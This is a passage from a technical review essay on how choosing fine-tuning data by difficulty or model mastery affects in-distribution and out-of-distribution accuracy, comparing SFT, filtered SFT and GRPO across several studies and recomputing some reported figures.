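Training only on HighlyKnown facts, which the model always gets right, gives accuracy 3 points lower than training on MaybeKnown facts, which it gets right only some of the time. Most of the gap comes from MaybeKnown test questions, where the HighlyKnown-trained model scores 60.1% at the early-stopping point and the MaybeKnown-trained model scores 69.9%. Training on MaybeKnown facts seems to help the model retrieve other facts of that kind.

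But with early stopping, the natural mixture does just as well as MaybeKnown examples. The 0.1-point difference is not statistically significant, even though over a third of the mixture is Unknown and less than a quarter is MaybeKnown. After 50 epochs, the gap grows to a significant 1.4 points. Selecting MaybeKnown examples therefore protects against training for too long, but adds almost nothing for a developer who already uses early stopping. All the scores in the table are in-distribution. Gekhman and colleagues used the seven unseen relations only in the experiments on the share of Unknown examples, so they did not test whether MaybeKnown examples have any advantage on new topics.

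Li, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Gradual Learning*, extended the MaybeKnown result with a second round of fine-tuning. They fine-tuned on MaybeKnown facts, sorted the pool again with the new model, and then fine-tuned that model on the facts that were now MaybeKnown, plus a 20% sample of the HighlyKnown facts to limit forgetting. Accuracy for Qwen2-7B rose from 29.9% before fine-tuning to 33.0% after one round and 33.8% after two. Accuracy for LLaMA-3-8B rose from 31.6% to 39.2% and then 39.6%. A third round did not improve accuracy for Qwen2-7B. They did not test OOD accuracy.

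Li and colleagues' second sorting also shows how unstable the categories are. After the first round, 6,821 facts that Qwen2-7B had originally failed under greedy decoding counted as MaybeKnown, although none had been in the training set. When they sorted the facts twice with the same untrained model, 5,285 made that move by chance. The 3,618 facts that jumped to HighlyKnown are better evidence of a real change, since no fact did so in the repeat test.

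### Teaching the model to decline

Unknown examples can also be useful if their answers are replaced with "I don't know". Gekhman and colleagues did this in the set that was half Unknown. The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, compared with 43.0% when it answered everything. Training for 50 epochs no longer reduced accuracy on the questions it answered. But the model got fewer questions right overall, 36.3% of the test set (61.8% of 58.7%) instead of 43.0%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

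The same tradeoff between accuracy and coverage appears in long answers. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) split 3,468 assistant replies into separate claims, tested the base model (Qwen3-4B-Base) on each one, and had another model rewrite the replies without the claims the base model could not recall. They then asked the fine-tuned models for biographies of 500 people. Evidence supported 56% of the claims from the model trained on the rewritten replies, compared with 36% for the model trained on the originals. But the model trained on the rewritten replies declined 252 of the 500 requests, while the other declined only 4, and it made 2,561 supported claims, compared with 5,061 for the other. Becker and colleagues describe the result as more conservative responding, not as better knowledge at equal coverage.

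### Five tiers and fourteen new topics

In 2025, Ye and colleagues made the OOD comparison that the SliCK experiments lack. They fine-tuned five of Meta's models (LLaMA-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and LLaMA-3 with 8 and 70 billion) on ten location topics from EntityQuestions, such as birthplaces, capitals and headquarters. The OOD test covers the other 14 topics, which include founders, spouses and athletes' positions. They trained on one tier at a time, from tier 0, which the base model never completes correctly, to tier 4, which it completes correctly more than 75% of the time. For each tier, they used training sets of 60 to 1,920 examples as well as the entire tier. They balanced the topics and trained for a single pass through the data.

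Accuracy for the LLaMA-3 models reportedly peaked at 240 examples in every tier, though the peak varies for the LLaMA-2 models. According to the abstract, models trained on 1,920 examples do up to 14% worse than models trained on 240. That figure seems to compare 1,920 examples from tier 0 with 240 from tier 2, so it mixes the effect of size with the effect of mastery. Within tier 0 alone, LLaMA-3-8B loses 8.9 points of in-distribution accuracy. Training length also differs. Every run makes one pass with a batch size of 8, so 240 examples give 30 updates and 1,920 give 240 updates, and part of the apparent effect of more data may come from longer training.

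At 1,920 examples the tiers differ clearly.

| Training tier | 8B, ID | 8B, OOD | 70B, ID | 70B, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.5 | 46.2 | 40.8 | 52.9 |
| 1 | 52.7 | 50.8 | 51.0 | 55.4 |
| 2 | 57.5 | 53.7 | 54.9 | 57.7 |
| 3 | 55.2 | 51.0 | 54.1 | 55.8 |
| 4 | 53.9 | 50.3 | 51.8 | 53.3 |
| Best minus worst | 12.1 | 7.5 | 14.2 | 4.8 |

Training on the middle tier gives the highest accuracy in all four columns. The choice of tier matters about 60% as much on new topics as on the training topics for the 8B model, and about a third as much for the 70B model. Tier 0 accounts for much of the 8B model's OOD spread, since the best and worst of the other four tiers are only 3.5 points apart. The 70B model, however, did almost as badly on new topics when trained on the facts it knew best as when trained on the facts it didn't know at all.

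On the OOD test, tier 2 beats the runner-up by 2.7 points for the 8B model and 1.9 for the 70B model. Ye and colleagues report the variation between runs on different random training sets, though they give the number of runs as five in one place and three in another. The variation is largest for tiers 3 and 4. The 8B lead looks solid, but the 70B lead is less certain.

### What happens when the test tiers keep their real sizes

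Ye and colleagues calculated the scores in the table by sorting the test questions into the same five tiers and averaging the five tiers' accuracies. For the 8B model, tier 4 has 556 of the 11,613 OOD questions (5%) and tier 0 has 4,127 (36%), but each tier counts for a fifth of the score. This gives a lot of weight to questions that the base model could already answer, so the scores are higher than the share of questions that the models answered correctly.

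The 8B model trained on tier 2 scores 1.45%, 25.02%, 70.52%, 83.66% and 87.89% on test tiers 0 to 4, respectively. Weighting these scores by the tier sizes that Ye and colleagues publish gives an overall accuracy of 30.3%.

| Training tier | 8B, tiers equal | 8B, by tier size | 70B, tiers equal | 70B, by tier size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.2 | 24.3 | 52.9 | 39.4 |
| 1 | 50.8 | 28.7 | 55.4 | 42.4 |
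| 2 | 53.7 | 30.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 |
| 3 | 51.0 | 28.0 | 55.8 | 41.2 |
| 4 | 50.3 | 26.2 | 53.3 | 38.1 |

Tier 2 still comes first for both models, so the main finding doesn't depend on the metric. Tier 1 replaces tier 3 in second place. For the 70B model, tier 4 drops below tier 0 and becomes the worst training set, although the 1.3-point gap is small given how much the tier 4 runs vary.

The order changes because most OOD questions belong to tiers 0 and 1. Almost no training data helps with tier 0, where no 8B model gets more than 2% right. The choice of training data matters more for tier 1 questions, which make up 39% of the test. The 8B model answers 25% of them correctly after training on tier 2 and 18% after training on tier 4. On tier 4 questions, those two models are within one percentage point of each other. As in the SliCK experiments, training only on well-known facts mainly hurts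 accuracy on questions that the model could answer some of the time.

### Other models, and only 60 examples

In the earlier 2024 study by Ye and colleagues, the middle tier did not consistently give the best results. The study used 12 location topics for training and 12 other topics to test out-of-distribution accuracy. Its main comparison of tiers used only 60 training examples, or about four updates.

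| Base model | Best training tier, OOD | Worst training tier, OOD |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | Tier 1 (49.4) | Tier 3 (39.5) |
| LLaMA-2-13B | Tier 2 (39.4) | Tier 4 (26.9) |
| LLaMA-3-8B | Tier 2 (42.4) | Tier 0 (32.0) |
| Qwen-2-7B | Tier 3 (52.4) | Tier 0 (43.3) |

The study recommends higher-mastery data overall, which fits most of its in-distribution results. On new topics, however, a high tier was the worst choice for both LLaMA-2 models. The exact ranking is not very reliable, because with so few examples the scores vary widely between random training sets, with standard deviations above 10 points in the most extreme case. Still, the best tier may differ between base models.

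### The random control

Even if the middle tier is the best single tier, it may not be better than not selecting at all. As a relevant control, in an appendix to their 2025 study, Ye and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B on a random mixture of all tiers, tried several sizes and reported the best result.

| Model | ID | OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Best single tier, 1,920 examples | 58.80 | 54.04 |
| Random mixture, best size | 58.67 | 53.88 |
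| LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's own chat version | 53.83 | 54.14 |

Sorting 75,944 facts by mastery and training on only the best tier gained 0.13 points over a mixture on the ID test and 0.16 on the OOD test. These figures don't support Ye and colleagues' claim that dividing the data significantly improves performance. The comparison slightly disadvantages the single tier, because the mixture could use whichever size worked best while the tier stayed at 1,920 examples. Still, the small gain agrees with the near-tie between MaybeKnown and the natural mixture in the SliCK experiments. Only 15% of the facts in the LLaMA-3-8B training pool belong to tier 2, and 63% belong to tiers 0 and 1, so a mixture may need only a modest share of partly known facts to do nearly as well.

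Meta's chat version, which never saw this training set, matches both on the new topics. The comparison doesn't include the base model, so it can't show whether any of the training improved OOD accuracy.

### Drift from the base model

To see what low-mastery data do to the model, Ye and colleagues then measured how far fine-tuning had shifted LLaMA-3-8B's predictions for the first token of an answer, using ID questions from tier 4. A plain KL divergence would mostly reflect a change of style, because the base model often begins with a filler word such as "the" and the fine-tuned model goes straight to the answer. To avoid this, they took the fine-tuned model's ten highest-scoring tokens and the base model's scores for the same tokens, and rescaled each set of scores to probabilities that sum to 1. They then computed the KL divergence between the two distributions, with the fine-tuned model's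 as the first argument.

Suppose the rescaling keeps two tokens instead of ten. The base model gives "the" a probability of 0.60, "France" 0.30 and "Spain" 0.10, and the fine-tuned model gives "France" 0.75 and "Spain" 0.25. The ordinary divergence is 0.92. Rescaling the base model's probabilities for "France" and "Spain" to sum to one gives 0.75 and 0.25, so the divergence becomes zero. This is the right result if the aim is to detect a change in how the model divides probability among possible answers.

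The divergence fell as the training set grew from 60 to 240 examples and then rose, most steeply for tiers 0 and 1. Across models, higher divergence correlated with lower accuracy on the same questions, which came from the training topics. This fits the idea that training on low-mastery data overwrites stored facts. It does less to explain why training on tier 4 gives lower accuracy than training on tier 2, since tier 4 training does little harm to well-known facts and its lower accuracy is on less well-known ones.

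To test whether the changes themselves do the harm, Ye and colleagues undid some of them. For each parameter they computed the relative change

$$r_i = \frac{|s_i - p_i|}{|p_i|}$$

where pᵢ is the value before fine-tuning and sᵢ the value after. They ranked the parameters by r and reset the highest-ranked ones to their original values. The table gives OOD scores for models trained on 1,920 examples.

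| Training tier | Nothing restored | Best score after restoring | Share of parameters restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.4 | 54.5 | 20% |
| 1 | 52.4 | 55.1 | 3% or 5% |
| 2 | 54.0 | 57.1 | 20% |
| 3 | 53.8 | 55.8 | 5% |
| 4 | 51.7 | 54.3 | 10% |

Restoring some of the parameters improved every model, tier 0 the most, but restoring 60% dropped all five below 1%. The starting scores differ from the averages given earlier (49.4 rather than 46.2 for tier 0), so the two sets of numbers shouldn't be mixed. The best scores are also somewhat inflated, because picking the best fraction from the test results favours fractions that scored well by chance.

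Ye and colleagues conclude that up to 90% of the updates in SFT add nothing to the model's knowledge. The 90% refers to the sum of the parameters' relative changes, and the top 1% of parameters account for about 70% of that sum. A parameter that moves from 0.0001 to 0.0002 has a relative change of 1, while one that moves from 0.1 to 0.101 has a relative change of only 0.01, although it moved ten times as far. Resetting the top 20% of parameters therefore removes over 90% of the sum, but not necessarily 90% of what the model learned. With those parameters reset, the tier 3 model's OOD score was already 1.6 points lower than with none reset.

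Restoration makes the choice of tier less important. The gap in OOD accuracy between the best and worst tiers shrinks from 4.6 points to 2.8, and the restored tier 0 model slightly outscores the unrestored tier 2 model. Tier 2 still scores highest when each model has its best restoration, 1.3 points ahead of tier 3, so drift from the base model probably accounts for only part of tier 2's advantage.

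## Removing the examples a model always fails

When Ye and colleagues fine-tuned models on one tier of facts at a time, the best and worst tiers differed by 5 to 8 points on new topics. The effect can be twice as large in vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. Lu and colleagues found that fine-tuning such a model on the examples it always fails can lower its accuracy by 14 points on unfamiliar kinds of image. They propose leaving those examples out, a method they call Difficulty-Curated SFT (DC-SFT).

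Lu and colleagues also use the result to explain why models trained with reinforcement learning often do better on OOD tests than models trained with SFT. One alternative explanation, from *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026), is that SFT generalises only to solution methods its data cover well. Lu and colleagues argue that GRPO learns only from prompts the model gets right some of the time, while under SFT the examples it always gets wrong damage OOD accuracy. If both claims are true, SFT without those examples should do about as well as GRPO on OOD tests.

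### Why GRPO ignores some prompts

The claim about GRPO follows from the formula given earlier for its training signal, an answer's reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose three of eight sampled answers are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean reward is 0.375, and the standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{3\,(1-0.375)^2+5\,(0-0.375)^2}{8}} = 0.484$$

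Each correct answer gets a signal of (1 − 0.375)/0.484 = 1.29, and each wrong answer gets (0 − 0.375)/0.484 = −0.77. Training then makes the three correct answers more probable and the five wrong ones less probable. If only one answer in the group were correct, its signal would be 2.65, so a correct answer has more influence when correct answers are rare.

If all eight answers are correct, the numerator is 1 − 1 = 0 for every answer, and if all eight are wrong, it is 0 − 0 = 0. GRPO multiplies each answer's contribution to the update by its signal, so the model learns nothing about the task from these prompts. Lu and colleagues also penalise KL divergence from a reference model, with a weight of 0.04. This penalty still applies when the signal is zero, but it only pulls the model back toward the reference.

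However, GRPO samples a new group each time a prompt comes up, so its filter is not fixed, whereas DC-SFT sorts the examples only once, before training. A prompt with pass rate q produces a mixed group with probability 1 − q⁸ − (1 − q)⁸. This is 99% at a pass rate of 0.5, 83% at 0.2, 34% at 0.05 and 8% at 0.01. A prompt that the model failed eight times before training can become useful later. The set of useful prompts can also shrink. *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) trained a model with GRPO on 100 counting problems of mixed difficulty. In the first 25 steps, 26–29% of groups gave no signal, compared with 61–70% at the end of training.

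### Training on one difficulty tier

Lu and colleagues tested the claim about hard examples on two tasks, using the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL. For image naming, they trained the models on 100 photographs from each of 100 ImageNet categories. They measured OOD accuracy on ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions, and ImageNet-A, which contains natural photographs that mislead image classifiers.

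The other task is visual grounding. The model receives a picture and a phrase such as "wine glass near bread basket", and has to give the coordinates of a box around the object. A box counts as correct if its overlap with the reference box is at least half of the area the two boxes cover together. The training data came from RefCOCO. The OOD tests, Ref-L4 and Lisa, have different kinds of phrases and images.

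For the 7B model, Lu and colleagues classed 49.0% of the ImageNet examples as easy, 37.5% as medium and 13.5% as hard. They classed only 5.6% of the RefCOCO examples as hard. They cut every tier to the size of the smallest, so each training set had roughly 1,300 ImageNet examples or 540 RefCOCO examples. The table shows the 7B model's accuracy before training and the change, in points, after 100 steps on each tier.

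| Training tier | ImageNet (ID) | ImageNet-R (OOD) | ImageNet-A (OOD) | RefCOCO (ID) | Ref-L4 (OOD) | Lisa (OOD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 78.3 | 57.3 | 41.1 | 85.0 | 69.3 | 68.7 |
| Easy | +1.0 | +2.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.5 | +1.6 |
| Medium | +7.3 | +1.4 | +1.4 | +2.0 | +2.1 | +1.1 |
| Hard | +7.1 | −14.1 | −6.2 | +1.5 | +0.4 | −1.0 |

Training on hard photographs raised ImageNet accuracy almost as much as training on medium ones, so a developer who looked only at the ID test would miss the 14-point loss on ImageNet-R. On grounding, hard examples changed the 7B model's OOD accuracy by a point or less. The 3B model lost 9.3 points on ImageNet-R, 5.0 on ImageNet-A, 3.5 on Lisa and 1.3 on Ref-L4. The evidence that hard examples lower OOD accuracy is strong for image naming and much weaker for grounding. Lu and colleagues don't report the variation between repeated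 runs, so the differences of one or two points are uncertain.

### Filtered data compared with the full set and with GRPO

The main experiment compares two filtered training sets with the full one. SFT-M uses only medium examples, which imitates GRPO's filter most closely, and SFT-EM uses both easy and medium examples. Every run lasted 600 steps, so a difference in the number of updates can't explain the filtered models' results. That was enough for one pass through the full data, or about 2.7 passes through the medium examples in SFT-M. GRPO used 16 prompts per step with eight answers each. These are the scores for the 7B model.

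| Model | ImageNet (ID) | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | Ref-L4 | Lisa | OOD average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 78.3 | 57.3 | 41.1 | 69.3 | 68.7 | 59.1 |
| SFT on all the data | 93.7 | 49.6 | 39.1 | 72.2 | 69.6 | 57.6 |
| GRPO | 90.8 | 51.4 | 43.7 | 71.6 | 71.3 | 59.5 |
| SFT-M | 92.2 | 55.8 | 42.5 | 73.2 | 70.1 | 60.4 |
| SFT-EM | 91.4 | 55.9 | 44.6 | 73.4 | 70.5 | 61.1 |

Lu and colleagues report an OOD average of 62.10 for SFT-EM, but its four scores average 61.10. The improvement over full-data SFT is therefore 3.48 points rather than the reported 4.48, and the lead over GRPO is 1.62 points rather than 2.62. SFT-EM still has the highest average.

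Lu and colleagues measure all these improvements against full-data SFT. Compared with the base model, the results are mixed. On ImageNet-R, full-data SFT lost 7.7 points and SFT-EM lost 1.4, so the filter prevented most of the loss. SFT-EM beat the base model on the other three OOD tests, by 3.4 points on ImageNet-A, 4.2 on Ref-L4 and 1.8 on Lisa. Much of the improvement on Ref-L4 did not come from the filter, since full-data SFT also gained 2.9 points there. The ImageNet-A result is the best evidence that selection can do more than limit losses, because full-data SFT scored 2.0 points below the base model on that test.

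The 3B model's OOD average was 57.7 before training, 56.5 after full-data SFT and 59.4 after SFT-EM. SFT-EM beat the base model by 1.2 points on ImageNet-R and 5.3 on ImageNet-A, but by less than half a point on each grounding test.

SFT-EM's advantage over GRPO also varies. With the 7B model, SFT-EM leads by 4.5 points on ImageNet-R but GRPO leads on Lisa, and with the 3B model GRPO leads on both OOD grounding tests. GRPO's accuracy on ImageNet-R fell sharply between steps 300 and 400, so the size of SFT-EM's lead there may depend on when training stops. GRPO took 4.9 times as long as SFT-EM on ImageNet and 3.2 times as long on RefCOCO, even when SFT-EM's time includes sampling answers to sort the data.

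### How a few hard examples do so much damage

SFT-EM removes 13.5% of the ImageNet data, and Lu and colleagues did not run a control that removes the same number of examples at random. They did vary the share of hard examples in the 7B model's training set. Compared with SFT-EM, a set with 5% hard examples lowered accuracy by 3.7 points on ImageNet-R and 2.5 on ImageNet-A, and a set with the full 13.5% lowered it by 6.3 and 5.4 points. Roughly half of the loss in accuracy appears with little more than a third of the hard examples, which would be hard to explain by training-set size alone.

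Lu and colleagues suggest that hard examples dominate training because they have large gradients. The gradient g is the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each parameter in training, and its norm measures its overall size:

$$\lVert g\rVert = \sqrt{g_1^2+g_2^2+\dots+g_n^2}$$

The gradient norm was largest for hard examples at every step of training on each tier, on both ImageNet and RefCOCO. The slope p − 1 may explain this. If the reference name for a hard photograph is a single token with probability 0.02, the slope has a magnitude of 0.98. For an easy photograph whose name has probability 0.95, the magnitude is 0.05. In a batch of sixteen, one such hard photograph would have more influence than the fifteen easy ones together (0.98 against 0.75) if all their gradients had the same direction.

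Large gradients are not enough to cause the damage, because hard RefCOCO examples also had the largest gradients but barely affected the 7B model's OOD accuracy. Lu and colleagues used AdamW, which divides each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes, so a model trained only on hard examples does not take proportionally larger steps. Gradient size is therefore a better explanation for the effect of a few hard examples in a mixed set than for the difference between the hard and medium tiers. Scaling down the gradients of hard examples would test the explanation directly, but Lu and colleagues report no such experiment.

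### Wrong labels and unexpected names

A model can misclassify a photograph eight times because the photograph has the wrong label. Lu and colleagues describe hard examples as often noisy or ambiguous. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled ImageNet's validation images and found that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect, such as "pier" for a suspension bridge. A third of the images contained objects from several of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and 3.8% contained no objects from any of them.

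The 12% error rate is close to the 13.5% of examples that the 7B model always failed, but this may be a coincidence. Volkov and colleagues checked validation images, whereas Lu and colleagues used training images and only categories with one-word names. Training on the hard tier also raised ImageNet accuracy by 7 points, which would be surprising if most of that tier's labels were random mistakes.

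Another possibility is that the model recognises the object but calls it something else. Lu and colleagues accept an answer only if it matches the reference name exactly, ignoring capitalisation. To measure the effect of strict matching, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, asked Qwen3-VL, a newer model in the same family, to choose from ImageNet's list of categories. Its accuracy was 63.9% when any answer outside the list counted as wrong, and 66.7% when they replaced such answers with the closest name on the list. ImageNet also has separate categories for "notebook computer" and "laptop". When a photograph contains several objects, the model may correctly name one that the label leaves out.

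If exact matching also determined the difficulty tiers, the hard tier would include photographs that the model recognized but named differently. Training on them would teach the model ImageNet's class names, which would help on the ImageNet test and could hurt elsewhere. This would fit the smaller drop on grounding, where the answer is a set of coordinates rather than a name. But it does not explain why learning those names would hurt so much on ImageNet-R, which takes its categories from ImageNet.

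The choice of categories may be part of the reason. Lu and colleagues limited the ID test to the 100 categories in the training data, but they mention no such limit for ImageNet-R or ImageNet-A. If those tests include other categories, a model could lose accuracy by giving every object one of the 100 names it was trained on. Full-data SFT brought the 7B model to 49.6% on ImageNet-R in the 100-category experiment, and to 63.2% in a larger one with 200 categories and 100,000 photographs. The higher accuracy is consistent with this explanation, though the extra photographs may also have helped.

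One could distinguish these causes by relabelling the hard photographs, accepting synonyms, or scoring trained and untrained categories separately. Lu and colleagues did none of these, so hard photographs might be safe to keep if their labels were corrected. Relabelling the test sets would matter too, since Volkov and colleagues found that ImageNet's annotation problems carry over to test sets derived from it.

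### Full-parameter training, more data and reasoning

Most of these runs used LoRA. When Lu and colleagues updated all the parameters instead, the damage on ImageNet-R was far greater.

| Model | Base model | SFT on all the data | GRPO | SFT-M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 60.5 | 35.0 | 50.6 | 45.0 |
| 7B | 57.3 | 28.4 | 46.7 | 46.8 |

SFT-M beat full-data SFT by 18.5 points for the 7B model, the largest improvement in the study, but the model was still 10.5 points worse on ImageNet-R than before training. For the 3B model, GRPO beat SFT-M by 5.6 points, so filtering did not reproduce all of GRPO's advantage.

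With the 100,000 photographs, the filter's benefit on ImageNet-R depended on the model. SFT-M beat full-data SFT by 10.8 points for the 3B model and by 3.8 for the 7B model, compared with 6.2 in the smaller experiment. MiniCPM-V-4 scored 48.6% on ImageNet-R after full-data SFT, 56.7% after GRPO, 59.7% after SFT-M and 60.9% after SFT-EM. SFT-EM lowered its ImageNet accuracy by 5.1 points, while SFT-M hardly lowered it.

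Lu and colleagues also tried the filter on reasoning. They took 6,800 school questions with pictures, each with a solution written by a larger model, GLM-4.5, and kept only solutions with correct final answers. They used 400 of these to initialise the models, trained on the rest, and tested on multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks.

| Training method | 3B average | 7B average |
|---|---|---|
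| SFT on all the data | 48.5 | 53.9 |
| SFT on the model's own correct solutions | 47.6 | 53.2 |
| GRPO | 48.1 | 53.1 |
| SFT-M | 50.1 | 55.3 |

SFT-M came first on every benchmark for both models. Its gain probably didn't come from removing wrong reference answers, because the researchers had checked the answers. But SFT-M drops easy questions as well as hard ones, and without a score for SFT-EM we can't tell which omission helped. The table also lacks scores for the base models. GRPO did slightly worse than full-data SFT, so reinforcement learning had no advantage in this experiment that filtering could explain.

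### Whether filtering accounts for GRPO's advantage

SFT-M can match GRPO's OOD accuracy even if the two methods achieve it for different reasons. GRPO trains on the model's own answers, makes wrong answers less probable and, in Lu and colleagues' version, penalises drift. Any of these might protect OOD accuracy without a filter.

Chaudhry tested the filtering explanation with predictions registered before training. The base model was Qwen3-4B-Base, and the problems asked for operations on a range of integers, such as removing the odd numbers and counting what remained. The model had solved 73 of 100 training problems between one and seven times in eight attempts each, which counts as medium in DC-SFT. The supervised method was rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which samples answers from the base model, keeps the correct ones and trains on them.

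| Model | ID accuracy (%) | OOD accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 67.3 | 25.0 |
| Rejection sampling, all 100 problems | 69.6 | 27.3 |
| Rejection sampling, 73 medium problems | 66.9 | 28.5 |
| GRPO, the same 73 problems | 77.8 | 31.5 |

Filtering lowered the ID accuracy of rejection sampling by 2.7 points, although Chaudhry had predicted that it would recover most of GRPO's advantage. When both methods trained on the same problems, GRPO led by 10.9 points on the ID test. On the OOD problems, which had more steps and wider ranges, it led by only 3.0 points, with a confidence interval from −2.5 to +8.5, and over a third of its answers reached the length limit and counted as wrong. Repeating rejection sampling for three rounds, with new answers from the latest model each time, recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points on the ID test. At least in this setting, GRPO's ID advantage came mostly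 from something other than its choice of problems.

Chaudhry's experiment is a weaker test of whether removing hard examples protects OOD accuracy. In Lu and colleagues' image-naming data, a hard example has a reference answer that the model never produced in eight attempts. Rejection sampling can use only answers the model produced, so a problem it never solves adds nothing to the training set. Even without the filter, only 595 of the 7,961 training answers came from problems that the model had solved at most once in eight attempts, so the filter had little harmful material to remove. Chaudhry also didn't test a set of easy and medium problems, which gave the highest OOD averages in Lu and colleagues' main experiment.

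### GRPO on the hardest problems

Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) recommend hard examples for GRPO in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*. To measure difficulty, they sampled five answers to each problem in GSM8K, a set of school word problems. They then trained separate models on the hardest tenth of the problems, the easiest tenth, a middle tenth and a random tenth. They also recorded how often a group of eight answers was mixed during training, meaning it contained both right and wrong answers. The results for Qwen3-4B were as follows.

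| Training problems | Gain on GSM8K (points) | Steps with a mixed group | AIME 2025-I questions solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 3.5 | 3.7% | 5 of 15 |
| Middle | 26.7 | 24.5% | 4 of 15 |
| Hardest | 34.2 | 34.1% | 6 of 15 |
| Random | 29.5 | 19.0% | 5 of 15 |

The last column is the OOD test, one of the two exams in a difficult American mathematics competition. A question counts as solved if at least one of eight attempts is correct. The base model solved 5 of the 15 questions, so the reported rise from 33.3% to 40.0% comes from a single question. This is too little to show that training on hard problems improves OOD accuracy. The GSM8K results are much stronger, and training on the hardest problems also gave the best results for the other two models in the main comparison, beating a random tenth by 1 to 5 points.

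These results are compatible with Lu and colleagues' account of GRPO, because the hardest tenth of problems is not the same as the always-failed tier. A model has a 33% chance of failing all five attempts at a problem with a true pass rate of 0.2, but it can still produce correct answers to that problem during GRPO training. On the hardest problems, about a third of the steps had a group with both correct and incorrect answers, and only those steps gave a training signal. GRPO also never trains on a reference solution, so the other steps can't push the model toward text to which it assigns very low probability, the way SFT on a hard example does.

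*Aligning Thoughts with Answers* (2026) reports that, in reinforcement learning on visual grounding, training only on examples that an already fine-tuned model failed gave 61.7% accuracy at step 500, compared with 64.5% for random examples. The paper's final method excludes examples for which the model produced no correct answers, and draws hard, medium and easy examples in the ratio 1:6:3.

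## Problem difficulty, training-set size and harder tests

Hard problems are expensive to collect as training data because few people can write them and even experts often label them wrongly. A developer who wants a model to solve hard problems may therefore have to train it mostly on easy ones, so the test will be harder than the training data. Discarding the examples that a model always fails, as Lu and colleagues do, creates the same mismatch on purpose. Researchers disagree about how much this mismatch matters.

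### Easy examples in place of hard ones

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) tested whether easy training examples can replace hard ones. The main model was the base version of Meta's Llama-2-70B. The data were school science questions (ARC), high-school and college exam questions in five subjects (from MMLU), trivia that requires combining several facts (StrategyQA) and math word problems (GSM8K). Most of the difficulty measures, such as school grade, expert rating and number of reasoning steps, describe the question or the people who could answer it.

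They summarised each result as the supervision gap recovered (SGR):

$$\text{SGR} = \frac{\text{Easy} - \text{Unsupervised}}{\text{Hard} - \text{Unsupervised}}$$

All three terms are accuracies on hard test questions. "Easy" is the model's accuracy when given easy examples, "Hard" when given hard examples, and "Unsupervised" when given none. If accuracy is 50% without examples, 58% with easy ones and 60% with hard ones, the SGR is 80%.

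| Dataset | Hard test questions | SGR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Grade 8 | 96% | 86% to 106% |
| ARC | Highest expert rating | 98% | 62% to 134% |
| ARC | Most demanding cognitive skills | 100% | 80% to 120% |
| MMLU | College level | 97% | 38% to 156% |
| StrategyQA | 4 or 5 facts to combine | 72% | −21% to 165% |
| GSM8K | 6 to 11 steps | 79% | 19% to 139% |

The estimates are all between 70% and 100%, which is the paper's main claim, but only the ARC results are precise. The StrategyQA interval is so wide that easy examples could give no benefit or more benefit than hard ones. The SGR is also unstable when hard examples help only a little. If they add 2 points, a 1-point change in the "Easy" score changes the SGR by 50 percentage points.

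The results in the table come from in-context learning, which puts eight or ten solved examples in the prompt and does not change the model's parameters. Hase and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on 160 examples, for about 12 updates. They used QLoRA, a version of LoRA that saves memory by storing the model at lower precision. The SGR stayed between 70% and 100% on three of the datasets but was lower on GSM8K, the only mathematics set.

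Their explanation is that a few examples bring out knowledge the model already has, and that easy examples do this about as well as hard ones. Llama-2-70B solved 4.8% of GSM8K problems without examples and 56.2% with eight, too few to have taught it arithmetic. Learning the answer format probably explains part of the improvement, but they argue that it doesn't explain all of it, because prompts with the same format but different difficulty led to different accuracy on hard questions.

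Easy data can be the better choice if hard data cost more or contain more errors. When Hase and colleagues assumed that a hard example costs twice as much as an easy one, spending the same budget on easy examples usually gave higher accuracy on hard questions. On MMLU, easy data also did better when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong. But training data may be less useful if they are much easier than the test. On college questions, the supervision gap recovered (SGR) was 74% with eighth-grade science examples and 57% with third-grade ones.

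### Ten levels of difficulty

Kordi and colleagues looked for that limit with a much finer scale. They sorted the problems in each of six benchmarks into ten equal bins by item response theory score. They then fine-tuned a model on each bin separately, tested it on the other nine and compared its accuracy with its accuracy before fine-tuning. They did this with seven instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 14 billion parameters.

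Training helped most on bins next to the training bin, and the benefit shrank with distance in both directions. On distant bins, accuracy sometimes fell below its level before fine-tuning. On MMLU-Pro, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on the easiest bin did well on nearby bins but much worse from the middle of the difficulty scale upward. After training on the hardest bins of BBH, a set of mixed reasoning tasks, the same model was worse at easy questions than before. On ARC, accuracy showed almost no change at any difficulty level. On GSM8K, the Qwen models transferred moderately well across difficulty levels, but the Llama models mostly did not.

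Comparing only with the untrained model cannot show whether a random mixture would have done better than any single bin. Ding, Deng and colleagues (2024) included this control in *Easy2Hard-Bench*. They divided training data into seven difficulty bins, trained on each, and subtracted the score of a model trained on a random subset of the same size. The advantage over the random subset was again largest where training and test difficulty matched. GPT-3.5 Turbo generalised much worse when fine-tuned on the harder bins of GSM8K or of a set of competition problems than when fine-tuned on the random subset. They used one random subset per dataset, so the exact margins are uncertain.

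### Why the two studies disagree

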